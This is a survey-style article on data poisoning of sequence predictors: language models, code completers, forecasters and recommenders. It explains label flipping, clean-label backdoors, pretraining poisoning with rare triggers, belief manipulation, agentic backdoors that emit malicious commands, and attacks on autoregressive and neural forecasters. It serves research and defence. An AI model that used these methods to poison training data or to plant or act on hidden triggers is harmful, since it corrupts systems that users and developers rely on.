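# Data Poisoning Attacks on Unlabelled Sequence Prediction Models

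## Models that learn from unlabelled sequences, and what poisoning them means

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, and the model learns an error, a bias or a hidden behaviour from them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first such attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filtering. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) notes that most research up to 2022 dealt with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and especially with image classifiers.

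A sequence predictor learns to predict the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. The best-known kind is the language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as a system that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. To generate text, the system samples a word from those probabilities, appends it and predicts again. In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A code-completion model does the same with program text in a code editor. A time-series forecaster takes past readings, such as traffic counts or electricity demand, and predicts the next number. A next-item recommender takes a shopper's or viewer's history and ranks what that person is likely to choose next.

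None of these models needs a person to assign classes to its training data, because the next item in the sequence serves as the correct answer. The Stanford lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe the procedure for text as removing a word, letting the network guess it, and adjusting the network when the guess is wrong. This is usually called self-supervised learning, and it is the sense of "unlabelled" that matters for poisoning. Anyone who writes a page of training text supplies both the inputs and the prediction targets. There are no separate labels for an attacker to tamper with, so label flipping, the simplest attack on a classifier, has no direct counterpart.

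### Next-token loss and perplexity

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make the observed sequences probable. For a sequence of T tokens the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and perplexity is its exponential, exp(L). Suppose a model reads four tokens and had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, the loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Had the last token come as a surprise, with a probability of 0.001, the loss would have been 2.42 and the perplexity 11.2.

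The formulas also apply to recommenders, with catalogue items in place of tokens. Forecasting models are usually trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual values, which amounts to the same loss if the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width. In every case the loss is an average over all the data. If a thousandth of the tokens are poisoned, they contribute a thousandth of the terms, so a developer watching the average will hardly notice them, but training still lowers the loss on those terms along with the rest.

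### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus, most of it scraped from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open family of models. Their pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" uses 100 billion tokens selected for skills such as mathematics and code, and a further 50 or 100 billion accustom the model to long documents. Their post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes OLMo 2 runs in which midtraining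 still minimises the next-token loss, fine-tuning applies it only to the assistant's tokens, and preference training and reinforcement learning use other losses. Attackers have most reason to target pretraining. Companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand, but the pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to verify, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out.

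### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses the data, but what the attacker cares about is the model that somebody else will train on them. Let D be the clean data, P the poison, and A a score, to be made as low as possible, for how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{P \in \Phi} A(\theta(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

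Φ is the poison the attacker can place, for example at most a certain number of tokens. The inner problem, on the right, is the developer's ordinary training run, and the outer problem, on the left, is the attacker's search.

The attacker's objective, A, takes different forms. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) defines two for classifiers. An attacker who wants errors of any kind maximises the model's loss on clean held-out data, while one who wants particular errors minimises the loss on examples labelled with the chosen wrong answers. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applies the second form to language models. The developer minimises the average loss over all tokens, while the attacker collects sentences that disparage a product and minimises the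 loss on every token in them except the product's name. A model with a low loss on these sentences assigns a high probability to an insult after the product's name.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes solving the problem exactly by alternating between the two levels, which means training the model to a minimum, adjusting the poison based on the result, and training again. Each round requires a training run. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Trying a thousand versions of the poison at that price would cost $2.75 billion.

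Calculus offers a shortcut in principle. At the end of training the gradient of L is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how the trained parameters shift when the poison changes:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dP} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial P}$$

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters. It is easy to compute for a model with a few dozen parameters, and the early attacks on support vector machines and linear regression used it. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and a neural network's training may stop at a point where the formula doesn't hold. The same obstacle arises in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which deals with models that predict the next state of an environment. Even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the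 search for a better way to combine the two levels into one continues in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026).

Researchers have therefore approximated. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the training procedure backwards from its end point to recover the gradient, which spared them from storing every intermediate state and made neural networks a feasible target. Wallace and colleagues replaced the whole inner problem with one step of gradient descent:

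$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

where η is the size of the step. They then asked how A(θ′) would change with each token of the poison. Text adds a difficulty of its own here, since a pixel can become slightly brighter but a token cannot become slightly different. Their program used the gradient to rank all possible replacements for a token, computed A for the 50 most promising, and kept the best. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) regards most other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for the same two-level problem. The recent attacks on pretraining fit that description well. Their designers write the poison from a template or have a language model write it, with no optimisation at all, and then train models of modest size to find out whether it worked.

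An attacker often works with a surrogate, a model trained in the victim's place, hoping that poison that works on the surrogate will also work on the victim. This saves computation, and the attacker seldom has the victim's parameters, which may not exist yet when the poison is released. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish between attackers who know the learning algorithm but must gather substitute data and attackers who have the data but must guess the algorithm. Wallace and colleagues averaged their gradients over several clean models, trained from different random starting points and stopped at different times, and tested the poison on models trained afresh. Their results are evidence that poison transfers between models of the same design, but they did not test transfer between architectures, arguing that an attacker could probably guess the victim's.

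### What attackers want, and how to tell whether they got it

An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, which the classifier literature calls an availability or indiscriminate attack. This is the easiest goal to measure on a sequence predictor, because clean held-out sequences already contain the values the model should predict. If the attack works, the model's loss or perplexity on those sequences rises. For numerical predictions, the equivalent measure is mean squared error on clean data, which *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses as the attacker's objective.

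A narrower aim is to change what the model outputs on one subject, for every user who raises it. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and wrote poison in which an assistant always favours one side. They then tested the trained model on held-out questions, and counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative. This test needs no judge and detects small shifts, but it does not show that the model would write either answer. They picked the favoured product at random, so a clean model should already favour it about half the time. For the factual questions, they always picked the false answer.

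A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. With language models, the attacker does not always need to control that input, although NIST's taxonomy describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Wallace and colleagues used a product's name as the trigger, which ordinary customers type unprompted, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used one that can appear in a victim's own requests. In the work on classifiers, "denial of service" means general degradation, but Zhang and colleagues use it for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish only when it meets the trigger.

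The standard measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. A classifier's output is either the attacker's class or it isn't. Generated text needs a rule for what counts, and the rules vary:

- Wallace and colleagues read 100 generations and counted the negative ones.
- Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish if a separate language model gives it a perplexity above 100, which means, loosely, that the average token had a probability below 1%.
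- Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, generate text with and without the trigger and take a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as success.
- Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, compute what share of a list of target phrases turns up in the output.

Hu and colleagues check whether an agent's output contains a specific malicious command. They report both the share of attempts that contain it and the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts does. The second figure can be much higher. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of producing the command, the 32-attempt figure would be about 48%. That figure fairly describes the risk from an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it isn't comparable to a per-attempt rate from another experiment.

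A backdoor also has to leave the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. Jiang and colleagues check this by measuring perplexity on clean text, which a backdoor attacker wants to keep low, whereas attacks aimed at general degradation try to raise it. Souly and colleagues add a test with near-triggers, strings that resemble the trigger but differ from it. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's content appears reliably on the chosen task and seldom elsewhere. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also lists efficiency, which is how much poison an attack needs for its effect, and persistence, which is how well the effect survives further training.

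### What the attacker knows and controls

Fendley and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker manipulates only the data, and the victim trains on them with an unmodified procedure. Giving someone an already corrupted model is a separate problem, called model poisoning. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the data, the architecture and the training settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. NIST explains that the white-box case is used to test against the worst possible adversary. Much of the early work on classifiers assumed white-box knowledge or something close to it.

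Studies of pretraining assume a far weaker attacker. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker insert documents with any content, up to a budget that is 0.1% of the tokens in most of their experiments. The documents land at random positions. The attacker doesn't know the architecture or the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and has no influence on post-training. Hu and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the mix of clean data or any detail of deployment, including the format in which the agent receives its instructions. Souly and colleagues set the budget as a number of documents instead of a share of the corpus, which changes how dangerous the attack looks for large models.

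In these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves, so they take for granted that an attacker could get it in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) starts before that point, with an attacker who can post on the web like anyone else and run publicly released filtering tools on a draft, but who neither knows nor controls which pages a crawler will collect.

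## Label flipping, and why it does not carry over to next-token prediction

A classifier learns from inputs that have each been labelled with a class. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some of the labels and leaves the inputs alone. Someone attacking a spam filter, for instance, would mark legitimate emails in the training data as spam. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) investigated such attacks on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. It used rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treated the choice as an optimisation problem.

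Their training set holds n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where every label yᵢ is either −1 or 1. The attacker sets a switch zᵢ to 1 to flip a label and to 0 to leave it, and looks for

$$\max_{z}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} V\big(y,\, f_{S'}(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i z_i \le C,\;\; z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

S′ is the training set after the flips, f_S′ is the classifier that the victim trains on it, V is a loss and T is a test set. Flipping label i has a cost cᵢ, and the total cost may not exceed the budget C. Xiao and colleagues set every cost to 1, so C was the maximum number of labels the attacker could flip. This is the general two-level poisoning problem, except that the attacker chooses only which labels to flip and leaves the inputs unchanged.

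Trying every combination is infeasible even for a small training set. There are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues gave up on an exhaustive search after a month. Their algorithm, ALFA, looks for flipped labels that have a high loss under the original classifier and a low loss under the retrained one, so the boundary must have moved to fit them. It gives each label a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1, and alternates between training the classifier and adjusting the switches. It then flips the labels with the highest switch values until the budget runs out. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds.

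On artificial data with 100 training examples, 20 flips chosen in this way raised the test error of machines that can draw curved boundaries from 3.2% to 32.4% for one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% for another. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. Xiao and colleagues then took 200 training examples from each of ten real data sets and measured the share of labels they had to flip to raise the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With curved boundaries, ALFA needed between 2.2% and 22.3%, depending on the data set, and random flipping needed between 6.6% and 41.8%.

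The number of flips needed also grew with the training set. With straight boundaries, the share of labels that had to be flipped stayed roughly constant between 100 and 300 examples, so three times the data took about three times the flips. With curved boundaries, the share increased. On the a9a data set, for example, it rose from 7.7% of 100 examples (about 8 flips) to 14.1% of 300 (about 42). An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier by flipping labels has to outweigh the clean examples, and NIST likewise warns that simple label flipping may require a large percentage of the data.

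Researchers still use label flipping as a baseline wherever there are labels to flip. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with models that classify a table row using labelled example rows supplied at the time of use. The attacker relabels malicious example rows as benign and leaves their other values unchanged.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

A flipped label is evidence of tampering, because a person who looks at the input can often see that the label is wrong. The usual way of planting a backdoor in a classifier has the same weakness, because the attacker adds a trigger to examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, call this a dirty-label attack and give the example of a tweet full of hate speech that is labelled as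 containing none. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) measured how easily an inspector could find dirty labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, and they were plainly mislabelled. But when they added the trigger only to correctly labelled images, the backdoor mostly failed to form. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. If a model can already recognise a bird from its shape, training does little to make it associate the label "bird" with a pattern in the corner.

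They solved this by making the poisoned images harder for a model to recognise. They either used an image generator to blend a picture slightly towards another class, or made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. A person would still call the result a bird, but the trigger was now easier to learn than the bird itself, and the backdoor worked.

Clean labels can also serve an attacker who wants to change the model's answer on one particular input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started from an ordinary image b of one class and a target image t of another, and computed a poison image

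$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image, taken just before the final layer. The second term keeps the poison looking like b, so an honest labeller gives it b's class. The first term moves it close to t inside the network. When training places the poison on b's side of the boundary, t tends to go with it. One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials on a model that distinguished dogs from fish, but in these trials the victim retrained only the last layer. When the victim retrained every layer, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poison images for each target, and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

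NIST regards the clean-label attacker as more realistic for classifiers, because someone other than the attacker often assigns the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus programs label it as malware or not. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, points out that clean-label poison also passes inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

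### Changing one token in a sequence

Both kinds of attack assume that the input and the label are separate, and that an attacker can change either one without changing the other. In next-token prediction, the same text serves as both. If each word is a token, the model learns four predictions from the sentence "The bridge is open", starting from an empty context. Suppose an attacker replaces "bridge" with "tunnel".

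| Position | Clean context → target | Altered context → target | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) → The | (start) → The | Nothing |
| 2 | The → bridge | The → tunnel | The target |
| 3 | The bridge → is | The tunnel → is | The context |
| 4 | The bridge is → open | The tunnel is → open | The context |

Replacing token k in a sequence of T tokens changes the target at position k and the context of all T − k later predictions, but leaves the k − 1 earlier predictions as they were. The edit therefore alters T − k + 1 terms of the next-token loss, whereas flipping a label alters one term of a classifier's loss. For example, replacing the hundredth token in a 500-token document alters 401 terms of the loss. Inserting a whole document of that length adds 500 context-target pairs, all written by the attacker.

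The last token of a sequence is a partial exception. Replacing "open" with "closed" changes a target without changing any context, which is the closest equivalent to flipping a label in the example sentence. But if the text continues, "closed" becomes part of the context for every later token. A clean-label attacker alters images and leaves their labels unchanged. Altering contexts without changing any targets is impossible when the loss covers every token, because each token in a context is also a target.

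A similar dependence appears when a trained model generates text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) examines mathematical guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same unless an attacker changes more than a certain number of training examples. Such a guarantee for the tenth word of a generated answer assumes that the first nine words are fixed. If poison changes the third word, the model computes the tenth from a different context and the guarantee no longer holds.

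The number of possible outputs causes another difficulty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. In a two-class problem, an attacker who makes the model wrong also makes it give the answer they want. A text answer can change without becoming the one the attacker wants, since a different opening word may be harmless while a different quantity in a set of instructions may not be. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define one guarantee that an answer stays unchanged and another that the model does not give a particular harmful answer. Their work concerns labelled or ranked examples in post-training, but later tokens depend on earlier ones in the same way in any model that writes one token at a time.

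### Why re-labelling does not help

In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) describes next-token prediction as classification, with the context as the input and the next token as the class. He also points out that the same context occurs many times in a text corpus with different continuations, whereas each image in an ordinary classification data set has one label. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the next word might be "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. The model therefore has to learn a distribution over next tokens for each context.

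An inspector who doubts the label on a photograph can hide it and ask another person what the photograph shows. This check doesn't work for next-token prediction, because several words can plausibly follow the same text. If the inspector hides the last word of "The bridge is open" and asks for the next word, the answer may be "closed", "old" or "long", and none of these would prove that anyone had tampered with the sentence. Recomputing the targets from the document doesn't help either, because it returns the same tokens the attacker wrote.

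Fendley and colleagues propose measuring how well an attack meets the clean-label condition by having people label the altered examples and counting how often they disagree with the attacker's labels. This doesn't work for pretraining documents, because the label at each position is just the next token in the text. In that formal sense, every poisoned document has clean labels. The document may still contain a lie, but finding it takes knowledge of the subject, and comparing inputs with labels will not reveal it. Much harmful poison isn't false at all, such as a string followed by gibberish or an opinion repeated many times.

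The difficulty also affects tasks in which the input and the output are separate. In *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) studied the fine-tuning of language models to summarise and complete texts. They argue that "dirty label" becomes ambiguous there, because a text generator lacks a classifier's short, fixed list of labels. An article has many acceptable summaries, so there is no single correct label to flip and no obvious opposite to flip it to. The argument is strongest for subtle changes, such as leaving one important fact out of a summary. If the summary is about a different subject, any reader would see that it is wrong, and "dirty label" still describes the poison well enough.

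Clean-label attacks also need some reinterpretation for text. An attacker can keep an image's label valid by limiting how much the pixels change. Fendley and colleagues observe that a very small change to a sentence, such as inserting "no", can reverse its meaning. Attackers who want to preserve a text's label therefore use synonyms or rewrite whole sentences.

### Where the analogy survives

Label flipping works almost unchanged on the parts of a language model's training that use human judgements. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists two kinds of label in this setting: class tags in classification tasks, and preference labels that record which of two answers is better. An attacker can reverse either without changing the text.

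For generated text, the closest equivalent of a dirty-label backdoor is a trigger followed by a wrong continuation. Jiang and colleagues built such a poison by taking an article and its correct summary, inserting a trigger into the article, and replacing the summary with an unrelated passage they had chosen. Their fine-tuning loss covers only the summary's tokens, with the article serving as context, so the attacker can alter the article and summary separately, much as with an image and its class. In pretraining, nothing marks where the input ends and the output begins. The attacker writes the trigger and the continuation into one document, and the model learns to predict the trigger's tokens along with everything else.

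Poisoning methods that work on classifiers don't necessarily work on generators. Jiang and colleagues found that rare words, which are very effective triggers in text classification, were ineffective in their generation tasks. They partly attributed this to length, since one rare word makes up a much smaller share of a long article than of a short review. Their experiments used two small models, T5-small and GPT-2, and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the finding may not apply to other training methods.

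Tsipras and colleagues' explanation for their failed clean-label backdoors probably does carry over to next-token prediction. Their models did not learn to use the trigger when the rest of the image was enough to predict the label. Similarly, a model learns little about a trigger from a document that continues in the ordinary way after it, because the other preceding words already make the continuation likely. If those words make the continuation unexpected, the trigger is the best available clue to it.

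### Counting continuations

Some simple arithmetic shows why a rare trigger is so useful to an attacker. Imagine a model that predicts by counting. Its probability for a token z after a context c is

$$\hat p(z\mid c)=\frac{\text{number of times } z \text{ follows } c}{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurs}}$$

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) uses this ratio to describe a language model's training data. Thrampoulidis writes the next-token loss as the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, plus a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. That term is zero only when the probabilities and frequencies match, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces this ratio.

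Suppose a common context occurs 10,000 times in a clean corpus, and an attacker adds 250 more occurrences, each followed by the same malicious token. If that token never follows the context in the clean data, it gets 250/10,250 of the probability, or 2.4%. If the clean corpus is ten times larger and the context is proportionally more frequent, the share falls to 250/100,250, or about 0.25%. To reach half the probability, the attacker would need 10,000 poisoned occurrences in the smaller corpus and 100,000 in the larger one. As with the label flips of Xiao and colleagues, the attacker has to add poisoned examples in proportion to the clean data.

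If the context is a trigger string that nobody has written before, the clean corpus contains no continuations of it, so the attacker's token accounts for 250 of 250 continuations, or 100%. Enlarging the clean corpus reduces the poison's share of all tokens but adds no continuations of the trigger, so the figure stays at 100%. This suggests that the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share of the corpus, which is consistent with experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of several sizes.

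This is an intuition based on counting, not a proof about neural networks. A network uses the same parameters for all contexts instead of keeping a separate tally for each, so clean text that resembles the trigger can influence what it predicts after the trigger. Long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so the network also has to learn to respond to the trigger and ignore the words before it. Thrampoulidis proves his results for linear models with fixed representations of each context. Even there, the model only approaches the observed frequencies as its parameters grow without limit, because it always gives some probability to tokens that never occurred.

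The counting model also overstates how easily poisoning works, because it gives the malicious token a probability of 100% after a single poisoned document, just as it does after 250. Only experiments can show how many repetitions a real network needs to learn the trigger, and whether the trigger still works after further training on clean text.

Rare triggers also give attackers an advantage in image classification. If the trigger is a new pattern in the corner of an image, no clean examples contain it, so none counteract what the classifier learns from the poisoned ones. This helps to explain why small amounts of poison can plant backdoors in classifiers. The scaling that Xiao and colleagues measured applies to attacks that aim at general damage.

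### Two boundary cases

Some attacks on unlabelled data still work by making the model assign a wrong class. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked image classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. During training, such a classifier predicts a class for each unlabelled image and treats confident predictions as real labels. Carlini picked a target image and a correctly labelled image of the desired class, then added unlabelled blends that changed gradually from the labelled image to the target. The classifier first assigned the desired class to the blends closest to the labelled image. Each newly classified blend made the same prediction more likely for the next one, until the target also received that class.

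With 0.1% of the unlabelled images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials across three data sets and three training methods. With 0.5% poisoned, it succeeded in 91%. More accurate training methods were easier to poison, perhaps because they learn more from the unlabelled data. When the attacker knew none of the labelled images, only about half of the attacks worked, even with 1% poisoned. Carlini's attack changes no labels, so it isn't label flipping, but it depends on the classifier assigning labels to unlabelled images during training, and a next-token predictor has no missing labels to fill in.

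The reverse case is a model that reads sequences but learns from class labels. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, used bank customers' transaction histories, in which each token is a code for a type of merchant. Their models read a whole history and predict one of two classes, such as whether the customer is married. In their simplest attack, they added a rare merchant code to 10% of the training histories and gave those histories the opposite label. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the rare code to the end of a history.

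In one comparison, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to between 41% and 86% of the triggered histories, while their accuracy on clean histories stayed the same. That accuracy was only 55% to 64%, on data where guessing would score about 50%, so it is hard to tell how well the attack would work on a good model. Although the inputs are sequences, the attack is a dirty-label backdoor, and a bank could find the altered histories by checking their labels against its customer records. If the bank instead trained a model to predict each customer's next type of purchase, there would be no separate labels to flip, and the attacker would have to corrupt the transactions themselves.

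## Poisoned time series, 2016 to 2026

A linear autoregressive forecaster predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few values. To look further ahead, it treats its own forecasts as observations and repeats the calculation. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out how an attacker who can falsify the most recent values should choose the false ones to bring the forecasts close to a chosen target. For instance, a trader who gains from high gas price forecasts may have some influence over the figures for gas stocks or demand that other traders put into their models.

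The paper's running example forecasts three days, calculating each day's value as 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. An attacker who wants Wednesday's forecast to be 1 can report Tuesday's value as 3.2, but this also lowers Thursday's forecast to −1.42 and Friday's to −1.31. The attacker can alter only two values, so they cannot set all three forecasts independently. For example, they cannot produce forecasts of 1, 10 and 10, because the model always predicts 4.4 after 1 and then 10.

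Every forecast is a linear function of the last d values, x, so the whole set of forecasts can be written as Mx, where the matrix M depends only on the model's weights. The attacker adds changes δ to x and looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big(M(x+\delta)-t\big)^{\top}W\big(M(x+\delta)-t\big)+\lambda\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The target is t, W sets how much each day matters to the attacker, and the last term is the cost of the changes. Alfeld and colleagues consider three kinds of limit. Someone who inflates a website's traffic with hijacked computers can add at most β visits a day and remove none. A trader with a stockpile can add at most β in total. In both cases the cost term disappears, leaving a quadratic program that standard software solves exactly. A paper mill that wants to distort forecasts of electricity demand can change its consumption in either direction, but larger changes cost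 disproportionately more. In this case the best attack is δ = −(Q + λH)⁻¹c, with Q = MᵀWM and c = MᵀW(Mx − t).

One test of the attack used a five-day model of US natural gas prices in 2014. One simulated attacker wanted peaks of 0.15 in the price forecast on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only raise past values, by a total of 0.1. The first attacker came close to both peaks. The second achieved the later dip but fell well short of the earlier one, which the model could have produced under looser restrictions. On 1,000 randomly generated models, the optimal attack clearly beat both the best of 100 random attacks and a method that adjusted one value at a time. The attacker needs to know the model's weights, but anyone who sees enough consecutive forecasts from a linear model can solve for them.

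An attacker who tampers with a live system must act at each step without knowing what comes next, whereas a company rewriting its accounts can see all the recent values before changing any of them. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, treat the live attack as a control engineering problem, similar to keeping a vehicle on a planned route. The attacker nudges the environment at each step so that the forecasts follow a target trajectory, while keeping the total change to the environment as small as possible. If the attacker knows the environment and the forecaster, and both are linear, the linear-quadratic regulator computes the best nudge from the current state. For nonlinear models, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. An attacker who doesn't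 know the models first estimates them from observations.

### Altering the data that the model is fitted to

Despite the title of the 2016 paper, neither of these attacks changes the training data. In both, the model is already fixed and the attacker falsifies its inputs. In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (2019), Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues describe the earlier work as a deployment-time attack and manipulate the training data instead. In their example, a company that is up for sale shifts profits between quarters so that the buyer will fit a model that forecasts growth.

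Fitting an autoregressive model means cutting the series into examples, each with a few consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. The same value appears in several examples. If a model predicts each quarter's profit from the previous two, changing the third quarter's profit changes one target and the inputs of the next two examples. Earlier attacks on linear regression altered either inputs or targets, so they did not apply to this case.

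The consequences are easiest to follow in a model with a single weight, x_t = a·x_{t−1}. Least squares gives

$$a=\frac{\sum_t x_{t-1}\,x_t}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}$$

For the series 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, the numerator is 128 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 170 and the denominator is 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 340, so a = 0.50. Suppose an attacker changes the 8 to 12. The numerator becomes 192 + 48 + 8 + 2 = 250, the denominator becomes 256 + 144 + 16 + 4 = 420, and a rises to 0.595. The last value is still 1, but the forecast three steps ahead rises from 0.125 to 0.211.

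The altered value is both a target and an input, and changing it has opposite effects in these two roles. Changing the 8 only where it is a target would raise the weight a to 234/340, or 0.688, while changing it only where it is an input would lower a to 186/420, or 0.443. A larger change isn't necessarily more effective. Raising the 8 to 16 gives a weight of 0.62, which is about the highest that changing this one value can produce, and raising it to 32 brings the weight back to exactly 0.50.

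With more weights and more altered values, the attacker needs a systematic search. Alfeld and colleagues use the Hessian formula for how fitted parameters respond to a change in the data, which is practical for a model with seven weights. They repeatedly change the series in the direction that brings the fitted weights closer to the attacker's, scaling the changes back when they exceed the budget. They tested this on 100 artificial series of 100 values each. Their loss is half the squared distance between the fitted and desired weights. For the easiest group of targets, the loss is 0.84 when the series is unaltered. A budget equivalent to changing every value by 0.025 reduced it to 0.393 on average, and eight times that budget reduced it to 0.294. The attacker knew the whole series and the fitting procedure. The changes would have been hard to see because the series contained random noise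 with a standard deviation of 1.

### BackTime: a backdoor in a neural forecaster

Neural forecasters predict many related series at once, such as the traffic counts from all the sensors on a road network. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in these models by altering their training data. At each poisoned point, their method overwrites four consecutive values with a trigger and the next seven with a target pattern, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall. As with poisoned text, the attacker writes the trigger and the desired continuation into one sequence and has no label to change.

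To use the backdoor, the attacker writes a trigger into the live readings, and the model then forecasts the target pattern. The trigger has to be ready before the readings reach the forecaster, so the program that generates it can use only earlier values. Both the trigger and the pattern start from the last untouched value, and a limit on their size keeps them from standing out.

BackTime poisons the timestamps that a clean model predicts worst, a choice based on an experiment with traffic data. Lin and colleagues trained a clean forecaster, sorted the timestamps into ten groups by the size of its errors, and poisoned each group in turn with the same simple trigger and pattern. The backdoor worked best in the groups with the largest errors. Tsipras and colleagues' image experiments are consistent with this result, since a model relies more on a trigger when the answer is hard to predict from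 the rest of the input. The attacker chooses which variables to poison, and might pick the sensors on one particular road.

The standard setting poisons 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables. Each poisoned timestamp involves eleven altered values in each affected variable, so unless the poisoned stretches overlap, they cover about a third of the time steps in those variables, or about a tenth of all the values in the data.

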